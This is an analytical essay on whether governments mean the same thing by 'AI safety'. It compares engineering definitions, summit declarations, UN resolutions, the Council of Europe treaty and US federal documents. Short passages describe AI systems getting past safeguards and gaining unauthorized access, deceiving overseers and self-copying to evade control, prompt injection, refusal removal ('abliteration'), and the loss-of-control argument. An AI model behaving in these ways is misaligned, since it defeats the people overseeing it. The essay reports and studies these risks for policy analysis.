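# Do governments mean the same thing by "AI safety"? Official documents of the United States, the European Union, China and international bodies

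## What would it mean for governments to agree on AI safety?

AI safety is the work of protecting people from harm by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers have discussed the idea for decades. Politicians took it up in 2023, when worry about generative AI, which writes text and makes images, led to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. Since then governments have written "safety" into laws, executive orders, technical standards and joint declarations, and several have set up public institutes to test the most advanced models.

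The term "AI safety" covers very different problems. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, a think tank briefing on American and European policy, applies it both to hiring software that penalizes résumés containing the word "women" and to bioweapons made with the help of AI. Two governments can both endorse AI safety, each with a different one of these problems in mind, and so regulate different things. Telling whether they agree requires a definition precise enough to show where they could differ, and engineers have one.

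### The engineering definition and its four blanks

Two international federations of standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish a guide for people who write technical standards. *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society".

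A product that is safe in this sense can still hurt someone. People fall off ladders every year, but a ladder is safe as long as society tolerates the risk that remains after good design. ISO/IEC says people commonly misunderstand "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It advises standards writers to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

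The same definition fits ladders, medical devices and software because it leaves four things for each law or standard to specify.

Definitions of safety can differ in what they protect. ISO/IEC lets the writer choose people, property, the environment or some combination. Biased hiring software does not harm anyone's health or damage property, so on a strict reading it falls outside safety. A government that wants to include it must add to the list, for instance fundamental rights. Another government might add public order or national security.

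Governments would need to agree on where harm comes from. Guide 51 covers intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behavior. Its examples of users are children, elderly people and people with disabilities. It is much less clear whether someone who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is a foreseeable misuser or a criminal for the police to deal with. The source of harm may also lie outside the model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how machines, people and organizations produce accidents together, to argue that no model is safe or unsafe in isolation. A facial recognition system that works perfectly can help its owner persecute a minority. A weather model can be wrong without endangering a flight, because pilots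 get live measurements and train for surprises. A government that accepts this argument will put duties on the organizations that use AI as well as on the companies that build it.

To decide how much risk is tolerable, ISO/IEC says to weigh factors such as social values, cost and technical feasibility, and to review the decision whenever technology makes further improvement affordable. It gives no number, and the IEC, in its own vocabulary, advises defining intolerable risk case by case. That is workable for a power saw, which has a long record of injuries, but the record for advanced AI is short. Dobbe cites the first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, which acknowledges that the field lacks the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical industries.

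Under Guide 51, either the committee that drafts a standard or the manufacturer can assess risk. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that AI policy has moved towards leaving this to the manufacturer. The leading developers write "frontier safety frameworks", documents that name the capabilities at which a model needs extra safeguards, and California requires large developers to publish and follow theirs. Meta's framework, for example, allows work to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta judges what is acceptable. Singhal may be a little hard on the laws, since publication at least lets outsiders dispute a threshold. But there is no obvious way for such a document to reflect the "values of society" in the engineering definition. Dobbe criticises expert reports on similar grounds, because the 2025 report listed its risks without explaining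 how anyone had chosen them.

### Safety and security

Engineers commonly separate safety from security by asking whether somebody meant to cause the harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and security as resilience against deliberate attack. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data is a safety failure. An attacker who uses specially written instructions to get past a model's filters and make it produce malicious code, a technique called prompt injection, has exploited a security failure. Some cases are both. When a person hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes, the hijacking is a security failure and the crash is a safety failure.

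Accidental faults and deliberate attacks need different tools, which Lin and colleagues illustrate with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text. The receiver repeats the computation, and a mismatch shows that noise has garbled the message. A checksum is useless against a forger, who can alter the text and compute a new checksum to match. To detect forgery, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a public body staffed to find accidental faults in AI models is not necessarily equipped to find attackers.

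Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". They use "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of the source code. By these definitions, using a chatbot to write scam letters is a safety problem. Lin and colleagues, who criticized the first edition for defining safety this broadly, would call it a security problem because it is deliberate.

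Singhal draws the boundary between safety and security differently. He judges safety by what society will tolerate across the whole system, including the people in it, and security by a policy that the owner has written, often for a single component. By that test, most of what AI laws and company frameworks call safety is security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both ideas. Some governments also use "security" to mean national security. The title of an official document is therefore poor evidence of what the document is meant to prevent.

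### Which harms belong to the field

Researchers disagree about which problems AI safety covers. The candidates are accidents, misuse, social harms such as bias and lost privacy, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes two views. On the Safety Conception, research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm of any kind from AI. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause.

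The argument for putting catastrophe first is roughly as follows. As AI systems become more capable, they will pursue goals over longer periods with less supervision. Training can instill a goal other than the intended one, and researchers have already observed this on a small scale in systems that learn from rewards. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to acquire them at people's expense. If people then lost control permanently, they could not learn from the mistake and try again. Because risk depends on severity as well as probability, even a modest probability of such a severe outcome is a serious risk.

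Another, more practical argument is based on division of labor. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, from the 2026 International AI Safety Report to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, cover the wider concerns. One can accept this argument without thinking that bias matters less.

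Critics answer with what Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the distraction argument. They argue that talent, money and attention are finite, so whatever goes to improbable disasters is taken from the effort against harms that people already suffer. In their view, marginalized groups suffer these harms disproportionately and must wait for justice until the speculative dangers have been dealt with. The paper also records a complaint in the other direction, from engineers who find that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague to build into a model. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of Chinese and international experts, gives the critics some support. It finds that crime and other misuse, corrupted information and failures in critical systems have already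 done tangible damage, and that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

Much of the disagreement is about how strong the evidence for loss of control is, and what to do if it is weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates most components of the loss-of-control scenarios as only weakly plausible, which matters to public bodies that must divide a limited budget among many risks. Yet it recommends more research into loss of control and warns against governing by probability estimates alone. The World Internet Conference is more cautious. Where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it wants dangerous-capability tests before release and thresholds fixed in advance. Weak evidence can lead a government to wait or to prepare, depending on how much it fears irreversible harm.

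Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad conception, partly for a political reason. How a field is defined determines who counts as an expert in it, and hence whom legislators consult. If AI safety means only preventing catastrophe, legislators may never consult people who study discrimination or surveillance. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. They seem right about who gets consulted, but a legislator with money for one program still has to rank the harms, and a broad definition doesn't help with that.

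The two research communities have so far done little to resolve their disagreement. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected 3,555 papers from AI safety and from AI ethics, the field that studies fairness and accountability, and used a language model to score how seriously each paper engaged with the other field. It classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile. The scoring is rough, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's own ratings at first matched the model's only loosely. Some papers, such as those on the robustness of image recognition, also have no particular reason to discuss fairness. Roytburg and Miller found the same separation in co-authorship. More than four in five collaborations on 6,442 conference papers were between researchers in the same community.

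Public institutions also differ in which risks they cover. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

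### Documents of different force

A government's commitment depends on the kind of document as much as on its wording. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it can bind private companies and set penalties for violations. The German Marshall Fund notes that a developer that fails to report its activities under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

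An executive order is a president's instruction to his own administration and has limited force over anyone else. In December 2025 President Trump issued one intended to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Many lawyers expected court challenges, because under the US Constitution only Congress can override state law in this way.

A technical standard sets out how to build, test or manage something. Companies usually follow standards by choice, but a standard gains legal weight when companies can use it to show that they comply with a law, as they can under the European Union's AI Act. A strategy or action plan states what a government intends to do. It may assign tasks to public agencies, but it does not by itself impose duties on companies. The US AI Action Plan, for example, directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate advanced models for national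 security risks.

Summits usually produce declarations. The Department of Justice Canada describes a declaration as generally non-binding, with political or moral force, whereas a treaty binds the states that conclude it. The United Nations' *Declarations*, an entry in its thesaurus, adds that a declaration still expresses "a commitment of will". Such differences in legal force complicate comparisons between governments. A European statute may be stricter than an American action plan partly because it is a different kind of document.

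### Four levels of convergence

Public administration researchers faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when politicians and scholars claimed that governments everywhere were adopting the same management reforms. Pollitt (2001), in *Clarifying Convergence*, replied that "convergence" covered several different things. Governments may talk about the same concepts, decide to adopt the same reforms, work in more similar ways, or obtain more similar results, and convergence at one stage does not guarantee convergence at the next. Britain, France, Belgium and Italy all adopted a national citizen's charter between 1991 and 1993, but Italy had to relaunch its charter in 1995, and in 1998 most Italians still could not remember hearing of it.

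Pollitt's scheme needs two changes to fit AI safety. Talk has to be split into wording and risks, because documents can use the same term for different dangers. Bengio and colleagues, for example, use "systemic risk" for the effects of AI on society, such as disruption of the labor market, but note that in EU law it means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Results are left out, because they are hard to compare when the harm is a catastrophe that has not happened. The adjusted scheme has four levels: convergence in wording (the same terms), in risks (the same dangers under those terms), in obligations (the same requirements for the same actors) and in conduct (comparable action afterwards).

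Two hypothetical states, Norland and Sudland, sign a joint declaration on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time. Each then passes a law to carry it out.

| Level | Norland | Sudland | Convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Promises "safe frontier AI" | Promises "safe frontier AI" | Yes |
| Risks | Names AI-assisted biological weapons | Names AI-assisted biological weapons | Yes |
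| Obligations | Developers must pass an outside test before release | Developers must publish a safety policy of their own design | No |
| Conduct | The government never appoints a tester, and models go out untested | The largest developer pays for outside tests anyway | No |

The two states appear to agree in the declaration. Norland seems stricter judging by the laws, but less strict judging by what happened to the models. Governments may also have reasons to go no further than a declaration (the first row). Pollitt writes in another paper, *Convergence: The Useful Myth?*, that a claim of convergence can be valuable in itself, whether or not practice follows.

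## What do international declarations and organisations mean by safety?

Since 2019 governments have agreed on more than a dozen joint texts about AI, including summit declarations, United Nations (UN) resolutions and a treaty. Most call for "safe" AI, but none defines safety as an engineer would, by stating which harms count and how much risk is acceptable. The texts usually name some dangers, though, and those lists are the best guide to what governments meant by "safe".

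### The OECD and the G7

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principle headed "Robustness, security and safety", AI systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and should pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks. This is close to ISO/IEC's Guide 51, which uses "not tolerable" instead of "unreasonable". Neither document specifies who decides which risks meet that description. The 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. Fairness and privacy come under a different principle, so the OECD treats biased hiring software as a rights problem, and it is doubtful whether it also counts as a safety problem.

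The OECD adopted a broader scope so that it could count AI incidents. In 2024 it defined an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a World Internet Conference report, uses data from the OECD's incident monitor, in which recorded incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Over 60% concerned robustness and digital security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability, so a count limited to injuries and property damage would be much lower. The monitor relies on news reports, so some of the rise is probably due to more press coverage.

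In October 2023 the Group of Seven (G7), seven large advanced economies whose meetings the EU also attends, published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started that year. Its stated aim is "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", again without a definition. It asks developers to look for a broad set of risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city. The list also includes "risks to health and/or safety", such as interference in critical infrastructure. The code therefore uses "safe" in its aim to cover every risk on the list, but "safety" within the list to mean roughly protection from physical harm.

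### Bletchley and Seoul

Two days after the G7 published its code, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses "safety" in at least two ways. It lists safety among the issues that need attention, alongside "appropriate human oversight, ethics, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection", which suggests that safety is separate from them. The next paragraph uses the word more narrowly, for "particular safety risks" that arise at the frontier of AI. The declaration attributes these risks to intentional misuse and to problems controlling systems whose behavior departs from human intent. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, adds disinformation as a risk that frontier systems may amplify, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The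 signatories therefore treat deliberate misuse as a safety issue, although many engineers would call it a security issue.

The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to little beyond working together. The first item on its agenda was "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern", so the signatories still had to work out what safety covered. The second was to build policies in each country, though the declaration recognised that approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

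China joined this declaration but not *Safety Testing* (2023), a narrower text from the same summit. This UK government summary of a session on the summit's second day records that ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta recognized the importance of bringing governments and developers together. The same ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration the following May, again without China.

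The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the three documents produced at the Seoul summit of May 2024. The leaders' declaration names safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". In an annex on scientific cooperation, the signatories state a "shared intent" to make their testing methods compatible. The third document, a ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU, is much more specific about risk than anything issued at Bletchley.

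The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. Of all the summit texts, this one comes closest to defining tolerable risk, which the engineering definition of safety leaves open.

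Even so, the ministers used "safety" loosely. Their principles for AI safety and security include privacy and explainability, which have little to do with risks such as nerve agents. Elsewhere in the statement, "safety" refers to using AI to help protect people from disasters and accidents, and to the safety of workers when factories automate. A delegation could support all of these without deciding which should come first in AI policy.

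### Paris and New Delhi

The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, moved away from frontier AI. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists "safe" between "ethical" and "secure" among several adjectives for good AI. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. The only AI risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see. Most of the statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration, and it contains no thresholds.

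Supporters of strong safety policy were unhappy. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from a British defense think tank, says discussion of risk was "excised" from the event, with sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks pushed out to hotels around the city. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of university slides, notes that the statement does not even mention the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit had commissioned. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who said the text "completely ignores" the consensus on risks from smarter-than-human AI that governments had reached at Bletchley.

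The United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit statement, for different reasons. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the British government found that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, warned the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back. China and the European Commission signed. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that every member state's delegation voted to endorse the statement, and lists it as a non-binding instrument ("NBI").

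A year later, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 countries and organizations. The text does not contain the words "safe", "safety" or "risk". Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories agree that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but they do not name any attack or accident. As remedies, they recognize "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the declaration contains no concrete commitments,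 only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capabilities.

### The calls of autumn 2026

Safety returned to joint statements in September 2026, when a smaller group of twenty-two leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They included the German chancellor, the prime ministers of Canada and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and gaining unauthorized access to real systems, and wrote that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." They did not define safety either, but they called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, and a possible international institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The leaders of the United States,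 China and the United Kingdom did not sign.

The Paris Call followed on November 9, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. Its main concerns are dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and risks from growing autonomy or misalignment (a model pursuing unintended aims), "including loss of control". The Seoul ministers listed essentially the same concerns, except for cyberattacks.

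The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publication of non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and rapid alerts about serious incidents. Governments committed to confidential channels for whistleblowers. Companies also signed, and the developers among them committed to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, even during training or internal use. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", the removal of a model's built-in refusals, which is a particular problem for models that anyone can download.

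The Paris Call is weaker on outside testing than the September one. It promises compliance with national safety standards, with independent third-party evaluation. But developers commit to supporting such evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices". Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain backed both texts. The wording was probably weakened because companies now had to sign it, although the published versions don't show who asked for which changes.

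The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and leaves the text open to new endorsements. The Dutch page, dated November 10, lists nine, adding the United Kingdom, Japan and Sierra Leone. The French and Dutch versions include "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference is small, but verification means checking that others keep their word, which is a sensitive subject in any international agreement.

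*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks, but that the United States did not sign the declaration. Neither did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked effective means of enforcement.

The United States did sign a different declaration that month. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes an initiative against the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology, signed by officials from ten countries, including the United Kingdom, India and Japan. Its signatories wanted to protect sensitive AI technology, whereas those in Paris wanted to protect society from AI models.

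| Text | United States | European Union | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Yes | Yes | No, but endorsed a G20 version | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul declaration and ministerial statement (2024) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement (February 2025) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
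| New Delhi declaration (February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | No | Yes, through the Commission president | No | No |
| Paris Call (November 2026) | No | No, but some member states signed | No | Yes, on the Dutch list |

Only two of these texts have the support of all four. The Bletchley Declaration does not define safety, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention it.

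### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, a March resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development. China was among its more than 120 co-sponsors, and the assembly adopted it without a vote. Unlike the summit texts, this resolution explains its phrase, describing such systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive", respecting human rights and international law, preserving privacy and serving sustainable development.

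The resolution's definition isn't much use because it is a list of desirable qualities, and apart from reliability, hardly any of them concern accidents or weapons. An explainable and inclusive chatbot could still help someone grow a pathogen. The resolution does warn about improper or malicious design and use of AI, chiefly because these could slow progress on the UN's development goals. This focus on development gave countries with few AI companies of their own a reason to support the resolution.

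China led the second resolution, in July 2024, on international cooperation to build AI capacity, and the United States supported it. The resolution mainly addresses unequal access to AI. It asks richer countries to help poorer ones with skills, infrastructure and technology. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which touches on American restrictions on exports of advanced chips. The government of a country with few data centers may reasonably worry less about people losing control of a frontier model than about having no say in how anyone builds one.

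Both resolutions cover only the non-military domain. The Paris statement of 2025 has the same limit, which an opening note attributes to "the approach of previous Summits". These texts therefore cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice but not a military drone that picks the wrong target. Diplomats negotiate over autonomous weapons separately, under a convention on conventional arms. Excluding military uses makes agreement easier, because no government has to discuss its own armed forces, but it leaves out some of the most obvious ways AI can kill people.

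The UN has since built institutions. Zeng and colleagues trace the steps from the two resolutions, through the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement, to a 2025 resolution that set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss what to do. The panel and the dialogue both have a non-military scope. The United States, which had led the first resolution, opposed the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

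Zeng and colleagues would like the UN to go further and become the center of a global system for AI safety. Secretary-General António Guterres has moved in that direction. He cannot oblige countries to act, but on November 23, 2026, he asked them to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

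### A binding treaty about rights

One international text, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is legally binding on the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed, but China did not. Signing alone creates few duties, and the convention takes effect only after five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it.

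The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must make sure that public authorities use AI consistently with all three, and must give people a way to complain when they do not. States must also assess risks and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Their measures have to match the "severity and probability" of the harm. Guide 51 defines risk by the same two factors, but the convention applies them to harm to rights and institutions instead of health and property.

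The convention makes little use of the word "safe". It appears in the heading of one article, "Safe innovation", which encourages states to set up controlled environments where developers can try out systems under official supervision. Another article promotes the "reliability" of AI systems. The convention does not separately address biological weapons, which concerned the Seoul ministers, although a state could bring them in through the right to life. Because the convention and the ministers set out to protect different things, a government could test every frontier model for its ability to help with weapons and still violate the convention by deciding asylum claims with a discriminatory algorithm.

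The convention's requirements are also loose for a binding treaty. It excludes national defense and exempts activities that protect national security. For private companies, a state can either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". American negotiators wanted that flexibility, and the United States would probably not have signed without it.

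### What a scientific report can settle

The Bletchley summit set itself the first task of identifying risks of shared concern, and it did this through the International AI Safety Report, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, so it leaves out specialized systems such as one that only scores loan applications. It sorts the risks into misuse (for example cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control) and systemic risks (such as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy).

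Within that scope, the report can settle a lot, because many of the questions are empirical. Researchers can test whether a model helps a beginner through the steps of growing a virus, and compare that help with what an internet search provides. They can also describe where experts disagree. American and Chinese scientists can accept the same result. At Seoul, leaders said they intended to use such assessments "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate".

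The report makes no policy recommendations, and it would lose some of its authority if it did. Suppose experts agree that a certain model would give a skilled amateur real help with a pathogen. One government might forbid its release, another might require filters on its answers, and a third might leave the model unrestricted but require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. All three accept the science but differ on what the model's benefits are worth, who should bear the burden of protection, and how far they trust companies or the police. More laboratory data would help them predict each policy's effects, but not decide which effects to prefer.

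The list of risks in the International AI Safety Report depends partly on a choice about which harms to investigate, and Bengio and colleagues chose to leave bias and privacy out of the 2026 edition. A government that treats the report's contents page as the official list of AI safety risks would be adopting that choice along with the evidence.

### Why drafters leave the word undefined

The simplest explanation for the missing definition is that fewer governments would have signed a declaration that included one. Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how people who disagree about particular cases can still accept a general principle, as drafters of constitutions often do. At Bletchley, China might have refused to sign if the definition mentioned fundamental rights, and the Europeans might have refused if it mentioned political stability. Without a definition,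 both could sign, and governments that had never discussed frontier AI together agreed that it could cause catastrophic harm.

A vague text can also lead to a precise one. Nobody at Bletchley knew exactly what the next generation of models would be able to do, so any fixed list would soon have been out of date. The declaration defines frontier models by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so the standard rises as models improve. It also led to a scientific report and further meetings, and within seven months ministers had described the severe risks of these models in detail.

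But those ministers did not include China's. Across these texts, the more precise ones have tended to attract fewer supporters. The New Delhi declaration names no dangers from AI and has about 90 endorsers, whereas the Paris Call names several and had the support of nine governments a day after its launch. The number of signatures is only weak evidence about the effect of any one phrase, because the hosts also invited different countries and the United States had a new president from January 2025.

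Governments may also refuse to sign a declaration because it is vague. The British government declined to sign the Paris statement of 2025 partly because it was too unclear, and later backed the more specific Paris Call. A government that wants other countries to act has little reason to put political effort into a text that doesn't require them to do anything.

The main argument against vague declarations is that they bind nobody. If governments have not agreed on what "safe AI" means, a government can claim that almost any policy fulfills its promise, including leaving companies alone. Analysts quoted by Daily Sabah had expected no concrete commitments in New Delhi, partly because the promises at the three earlier summits were so vague. Defenders of the summits can reply that declarations are non-binding anyway, so a definition would not have changed anyone's legal duties. This is true,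 but precise goals make failure easier to see than a general promise to keep AI safe does. For example, the Seoul ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds before the summit in France, and the statement from that summit contains none.

Diplomats have found it easier to agree on what could go wrong than on who must do what about it. The lists of dangers have become fairly exact since 2023, and the remaining vagueness is mostly in the verbs. Signatories "recognize", "support" and "take note", and the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration.

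Vagueness is therefore easier to defend at a first meeting than at a fourth. By 2026 governments had two editions of a scientific report and several public testing institutes to draw on, and could have written a more exact promise. The Paris Call instead commits signatories to "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", and leaves each authority to decide what is rigorous and what is safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, but their home authorities are American, and the United States did not sign.

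## What does "safety" cover in United States documents?

The United States has no single official definition of AI safety. Congress has not passed a general law on the subject, so the meaning depends on technical guidance, presidential orders that the next president can cancel, and state laws. The federal meaning has changed several times since 2023. Several states have regulated the most capable models, and California's law sets numerical thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe.

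### The NIST definition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes voluntary technical guidance, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework lists "safe" as one of seven traits of trustworthy AI. The others are valid and reliable; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair with harmful bias managed. NIST took its definition of "safe" from an ISO/IEC document, under which a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state in which "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered".

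This definition covers harm to the same things as ISO/IEC Guide 51. Biased hiring software falls under fairness, and an attacker's tampering with training data falls under security. The words "under defined conditions" matter because somebody has to define the conditions. For example, a medical chatbot might be safe for the adults who tested it but dangerous for a twelve-year-old.

NIST uses "risk" much more broadly than "safe". The framework's risks include harm to civil liberties, to a company's reputation and to the financial system. A company that reads only the definition of "safe" can therefore leave out discrimination, which the full framework covers. In 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI that lists twelve risks, including help with weapons, invented facts, bias, pollution from data centers and breaches of copyright.

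NIST states that its framework does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, which depends on the organization, the use and the law. It does say that risks of serious injury or death need the most urgent attention, and that a developer should stop work on a system whose risks are unacceptable until it can manage them. NIST also recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behavior. This recommendation reflects a modest, practical version of the worry about loss of control, and it predates the summits that took up that worry.

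### "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" in 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title. The order covered far more under that phrase than NIST had under "safe". It opened with a warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. The first of its eight principles was that AI must be "safe and secure", and later ones concerned workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy.

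The part of the order on safety and security was narrower. It mainly concerned the "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to produce CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Seven months later, the ministers at Seoul described much the same dangers, apart from cyberattacks.

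Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Until officials set a better threshold, it applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers can calculate the amount of computation before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do, but it is a crude measure of danger.

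So the order used "safe" in its title to cover nearly everything that could go wrong with AI, but in the section that imposed duties on developers it used the word for a short list of severe dangers. One can read this as a sensible combination of general aims and specific rules. It also gave people who disliked the civil rights provisions a reason to reject the testing provisions too.

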